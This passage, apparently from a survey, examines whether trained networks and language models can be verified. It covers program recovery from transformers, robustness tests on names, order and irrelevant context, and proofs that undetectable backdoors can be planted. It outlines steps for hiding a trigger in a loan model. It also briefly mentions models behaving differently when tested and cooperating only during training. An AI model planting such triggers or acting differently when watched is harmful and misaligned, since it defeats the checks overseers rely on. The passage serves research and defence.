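### Recovering a program from a trained transformer

If a network has no such structure built in, one can look for it after training. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) use two stages to translate small trained transformers into D-RASP, a programming language related to C-RASP.

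The first stage creates a separate variable for every path that information can take through the layers. The resulting program gives exactly the same outputs as the network if layer normalization is linear. Layer normalization is not normally linear, because it divides a list of numbers by a measure of their spread, but in many of the networks that generalize well, replacing the spread with a constant has little effect. The program for a four-layer network that finds the most frequent letter in a string has 16,201,616 lines.

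The second stage removes parts of the program that have little effect on its answers and replaces learned tables of numbers with standard operations where possible. For the network that finds the most frequent letter, only three lines remain, which calculate each letter's share of the string and choose the letter with the largest.

Huang and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 150. On 8 of 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, some network generalized to the longer strings, and the method recovered programs from the networks that did. The method failed for the other three tasks, which were copying strings with repeated symbols, adding binary numbers and determining whether the number of ones is even. They also tested 17 formal languages. Networks generalized on 14, and the method recovered programs for 9 of those.

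Some of the programs are easy to prove correct. One checks brackets nested at most four deep by comparing counts, much like the C-RASP program of Yang and colleagues. It is correct for strings of any length.

The proof applies to the program but not necessarily to the network. Huang and colleagues count a recovery as successful if the program and the network give the same answers on at least 90% of random test strings, and they tested no strings longer than 150 tokens.

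Extending the proof to the network would require showing that the simplifications never change an answer. When the task is to find the most frequent letter, this becomes harder as strings get longer. In a string of n letters, the counts of the two most frequent letters may differ by only one, so their shares differ by only 1/n. If the removed parts can shift this comparison by 0.001, the network may choose the wrong letter once n is greater than 1,000. A proof for all lengths would have to show that the effect of the removed parts shrinks as strings get longer.

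A proof that covers only inputs up to a fixed length could be easier, and the networks that Huang and colleagues study have a maximum input length anyway, because they have a learned embedding for each position. For strings of up to 150 letters, it would be enough to show that the simplifications, including the change to layer normalization, shift the comparison by less than 1/150, though the proof would also have to allow for rounding errors.

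The recovered program can also be used in place of the network, so that the proof applies directly, but longer programs may be hard to verify. Huang and colleagues prove that a large class of D-RASP programs, if their results are rounded, can compute exactly the same functions as C-RASP, which has no computable length bound.

### Size and generality

| Method | Networks tested | Guarantee | What the designer must know |
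|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry and continuity | Networks for sets, graphs and point clouds | Approximate, for functions that vary continuously | Which inputs of different sizes are equivalent |
| Training with a penalty on weights | Two layers with 64 hidden units | Close to Bellman–Ford on graphs of any size | The algorithm and the number of weights it needs |
| Discrete states | One layer, applied repeatedly | Identical to the algorithm on graphs of any size | The algorithm's state after every step |
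| Program recovery | One to four layers, up to 256 numbers per position | Can cover the recovered program, but not yet the network | Examples of correct answers |

The exact guarantee for discrete networks requires the most knowledge of the algorithm. If a designer has the algorithm, ordinary code can run it with less computation, so such a network is mainly useful as a component of a larger one. Program recovery can start from a network trained only on examples, but it has so far worked only for small transformers that each learned a single task.

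## Whether large language models meet the conditions of the theorems

An engineer can check the premises of the theorems about locks, rings and buffers by reading a description of the system. A language model's weights can't be read this way, so researchers change the model's input in ways that should not affect its output, then check whether the output changes. Like tests of ordinary programs, these experiments can disprove a premise but cannot prove it.

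### Changing the names

If a model is data-independent in people's names, replacing Sophie with Omar throughout a question must not change the answer, except to replace Sophie with Omar there too. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 models with changes of this kind. It turned 100 school arithmetic problems into templates and filled in each one 50 times with new names and numbers. Scores varied noticeably when only the names changed, and more when the numbers changed.

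Only the first of these results bears on data independence. Solving an arithmetic problem requires adding and multiplying its numbers, so no theorem about copying data implies that scores will stay the same when the numbers change. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) similarly distinguishes renaming a problem's variables from changing its mathematical setting.

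Newer models are less sensitive to changes in names and numbers. In *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 scored 1.3 percentage points lower with new names and numbers than on the original problems, o3 2.2 points lower and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.9 points lower. When the story changed as well, for example from a spreading plague to a spreading rumour, they scored 7.6, 8.7 and 6.7 points lower. These larger drops probably overstate the effect of the story, because a filter had removed many variants on which three other models all agreed, and many of those were easy.

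*INDUCTION* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. It replaces every symbol in 30 logic tasks consistently, for example P with Foo. GPT-5.2 solved 20 tasks with the original symbols and 22 with the new ones, while Gemini 3 solved 12 and 10. Differences this small could be due to chance. But data independence requires the same result on every task, and the totals could hide larger changes. For example, a model could solve two more tasks overall by gaining four and losing two, which would change six results.

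Language models usually generate text by random sampling, so some answers change even when the question doesn't. To separate this variation from the effect of wording, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares answers to different wordings of a question with repeated answers to the same wording. The four models tested were older or small. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, answers disagreed more when the wording changed than when it stayed the same. On one test, 6.6% of Qwen-3 8B's answer pairs had one right and one wrong answer when the wording was the same, compared with 17.2% when it differed.

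Current models also differ in how much their answers vary from run to run. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 problems in one set on every run, while GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 of them on all three runs.

### Four versions of an easy question

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests repeated runs and small variations together. The exam has 544 prompts in families of four, and each family is built from one seed question. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), the other three prompts in each family change the wording, objects or layout. In one prompt, the model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and has to count the ones at the front with no steam rising from them. Each seed question had to be easy for people, but at least one of five models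 had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts.

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, and they could produce a correct answer in every family given several attempts. But when they had to be right consistently, across repeated runs and the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. So even for the best models, a correct answer to one version of a question does not guarantee correct answers to the others.

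Part of this drop would occur even if the variants made no difference. If four independent answers each have a 97% chance of being correct, all four are correct only 89% of the time. The exam therefore measures reliability but doesn't show how much of the failure comes from the changes to the question. Its rates also don't apply to easy questions in general, because the seeds were chosen for having caused errors, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

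### Order and irrelevant additions

In the lock, checking processes 1 and 2 is enough because all the processes are interchangeable. Similarly, if the order of documents in a prompt did not affect a language model's output, we could check ten documents in one order instead of all 3,628,800.

Order affects how some models perform. *FormInv* (2026) reports that a version of Claude Sonnet failed 16.7% of items that reversed a comparison, such as writing 0 ≤ √x instead of √x ≥ 0, while GPT-4o failed none. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which reordering independent premises reduced accuracy in deductive reasoning by over 30%.

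Newer models may be less sensitive to the order of documents, but nothing in an ordinary transformer guarantees symmetry between them. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the processing of the second document can depend on the first, but not the reverse. A designer could impose the symmetry by running the model on every order and combining the results, but ten documents would require over three million runs.

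Many cutoff proofs also delete processes that play no part in a fault, or add processes that do nothing. The equivalent for a prompt is deleting or adding an irrelevant sentence. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that adding one irrelevant clause could reduce accuracy by up to 65%. In *MGSM-Pro* (2026), which tests arithmetic in many languages, changing the numbers and adding irrelevant context lowered the score of every model except Gemini 3.0 Pro by at least 6.5 points.

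Training may continue to reduce this effect, but it cannot remove communication between distant parts of a prompt. Attention lets any position affect every later one, and a useful assistant has to let an instruction in one place change how it handles the rest. Golsefid added conflicting instructions to arithmetic problems, from mild suggestions to false commands from an administrator. The four models tested were older or small, and each fell below 80% of its normal accuracy at some level of conflict.

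A model may also respond to signs that it is being tested, and so behave differently in small test cases than in use.

### A trigger that no efficient test can find

Even a model that passed all these tests could contain a planted trigger, a secret change to the input that makes the model give a wrong answer. Anyone who reads the code of the buffer that discards 7919 can see its trigger. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that for some neural networks, reading all the weights does not help to find such a trigger.

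In one example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company secretly wants to sell applicants a tiny change to their applications, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, that will get them approved.

The first method uses digital signatures. The company can use a secret key to compute a valid signature for any message. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature, but can't produce one without the secret key. The company adds a component to the model that treats one part of the application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the model's answer.

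This works for any classifier. If one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, then no efficient algorithm without the secret key can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. But an inspector who can read the network may notice that it checks signatures.

The second method hides the trigger from such an inspector too. It applies to networks with one hidden layer, in which each neuron computes the cosine of a weighted sum of the inputs. The weights in these sums are random and stay fixed, and training only determines how to combine the cosines into a yes or no. The company proceeds as follows:

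1. Choose a secret key, which is a small change to the input.
2. Choose weights that look random, but for which adding the key to any input shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn.
3. Train the rest of the network honestly on the bank's data.

Shifting a cosine by half a turn reverses its sign. Adding the key therefore reverses the sign of every neuron's output, which reverses the final decision.

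Distinguishing these weights from random ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use these problems to design encryption that should withstand quantum computers, though nobody has proved that the problems are hard. If they are, no efficient algorithm can tell the altered network from an unaltered one, even given all the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with a more common type of neuron, based on a different assumption.

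This is the strongest argument against a general theorem that would let us certify any network with a feasible check. Under the assumption, no efficient check can distinguish honest networks from those with a trigger, so any such check must accept some networks with a trigger or reject some honest ones.

The argument does not rule out a cutoff on input length. A 256-bit signature fits into a short input, so testing every input of that length would reveal the trigger. But there are 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possible signatures, and in a network that checks them, testing one input cannot replace testing many others.

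### Extending the result and defending against it

The second method covers only networks with one hidden layer. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to deep networks, provided that the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers do not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

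The trigger is a secret vector z. For every input x, the network gives almost the same output for x and x + z, even if the two inputs are very different. Someone who knows z could use this to make a system miss a difference it should detect. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find any two inputs whose outputs are nearly as close.

| Trigger | Networks | Inspector can see | Assumption behind undetectability |
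|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Any classifier | Only the answers | One-way functions exist |
| Cosine neurons | One hidden layer | All weights and training data | Lattice problems are hard |
| Secret vector z | Deep, with a fixed random first layer | All weights | None |

The last construction needs no assumption to be undetectable because the altered and honest networks have almost the same probability distribution. Even unlimited computing power therefore helps little in telling them apart. Bogdanov and colleagues also mention a 2024 extension of the earlier work to language models, but consider it far from practical.

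Attackers who cannot control the weights or the random numbers have less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can only add falsely labelled examples to the training data. If the model learns to recognize a trigger from these examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn to recognize it too. If the trigger is too hard to learn, as a signature check would be, the attacker cannot plant it this way. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, so the theorem does not help find an unknown one.

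Another defence is to detect the trigger when someone uses it. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study a setting where the defender can train several new models on the suspect model's answers to random inputs. Those inputs are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the new models do not learn it. If most of them disagree with the suspect model about a new input, the defender rejects that input. This works efficiently if the suspect model belongs to a class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently. For general circuits, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence works, again under cryptographic assumptions.

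We can sometimes remove a trigger without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To calculate x + y, we pick a random number u, use the program to calculate x + u and y − u, then use it to add the results. The three answers are all right at least 55% of the time, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

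The method works because addition has a known structure, which relates the answer for a given input to the answers for random inputs. The paper proves similar results for tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other functions. Most requests to a language model have no known structure of this kind.

### Flaws that nobody planted

Planted triggers show what an attacker can hide, which may be very different from what ordinary training produces. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues point out that anyone may be able to exploit a naturally occurring weakness, while using a planted trigger requires a secret key. Their planted triggers also change the input much less than exploiting a natural weakness does.

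Christiano and colleagues study triggers partly as an analogy for a model that cooperates only when it detects signs of being in training. They explain that the analogy is imperfect. In their setting, an attacker must be able to install a randomly chosen trigger, whereas a flaw that arises in training depends on the network's architecture and data. Developers can also examine the whole training process, which may help them find the flaw. But defences that train new models may fail because the same kind of learning produced the flaw.

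Kaneko's theorem gives some reason to think that training on labelled examples will not produce a signature check by accident, because such training cannot install a rule that is infeasible to learn from those examples. An accidental flaw may still be hard to find because it is rare, or because the network's calculations are hard to understand.

Bogdanov and colleagues show that even honest networks can contain flaws that no efficient algorithm can find. Since the altered networks are statistically close to honest ones, nearly all honest networks of the same kind must also contain pairs of different inputs with almost identical outputs. Nobody has a key to these pairs, so nobody can exploit them deliberately, but a theorem stating that such a network has no such pairs would be false.

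### Proving something other than the network

Some researchers therefore hope to avoid proving properties of a large network directly. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose using AI to extract what a network has learned, turn it into an ordinary program and prove that the program meets a specification. The user does not have to trust the AI that finds the proof, because a much simpler program can check the proof.

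*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a proof about the whole system around the model. The proof needs a world model, which describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier must then show that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

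Both approaches can deal with planted triggers. If an extracted program replaces the network, a trigger survives only if the extraction copies it, and then the proof should fail. A proof about the surrounding system can allow the network to produce any output. For example, suppose an AI can make payments only through a program that rejects any transfer above $1,000. Proving that no larger transfer goes through requires examining only that program. The proof holds whatever the network does, and for any number of networks that must use the same program.

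Critics doubt that anyone can write a suitable specification or world model for the harms that matter most. The payment program can check an amount, but not whether the recipient is a fraudster. A proof that an AI will not harm anyone would require a precise definition of harm and a model of how people and institutions react to its actions. If the model omits an important effect, the system can cause harm even though the proof is correct. Extraction is also difficult because what a large network has learned about language or faces may not fit into a program that anyone can specify or verify.

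Supporters can reply that a world model can allow a wide range of outcomes rather than predict exactly what will happen, as long as the proof covers all of them. This seems most promising for narrow applications with well-understood physics, such as controlling a machine. For a general assistant, a model broad enough to include every plausible outcome might rule out most useful actions.

Another reply is that statistical guarantees are enough, as they are in much of engineering. If three million independent tests under normal conditions produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in a million. This bound requires no knowledge of the network's structure, but it applies only if future inputs resemble the tests. An attacker with a secret key can choose inputs that random tests would practically never include. Tests of three cooperating agents also do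 not put a bound on the failure rate of thirty, unless another theorem connects the two sizes.

Whether such a limit is low enough depends on the application. At a billion requests a day, a failure rate of one in a million means a thousand failures a day, which may be acceptable for spelling mistakes but not for errors in large payments.

Automated proving is much more powerful than when Tegmark and Omohundro made their proposal. Kelly and colleagues mention two examples from 2026. One is formally verified, AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. The other is a reported formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Automated provers could also search for inductive invariants, rewrite protocols to fit a decidable class of formulas and verify long extracted programs, which would make Tegmark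 and Omohundro's approach much more practical.

No prover, however good, can settle every case of an undecidable problem or correctly prove that a faulty network is safe. If the lattice problems are hard, no efficient prover can reliably certify honest cosine networks as free of planted triggers, because it could then tell them apart from altered ones. The bank would need evidence about how the company trained the network. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers and require a proof that the company followed the agreed procedure, though producing this proof would take considerably more computation than the training.

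A prover also needs a precise statement to prove. The Riemann hypothesis is one, but nobody has precisely stated the claim that a general-purpose assistant will not cause harm.
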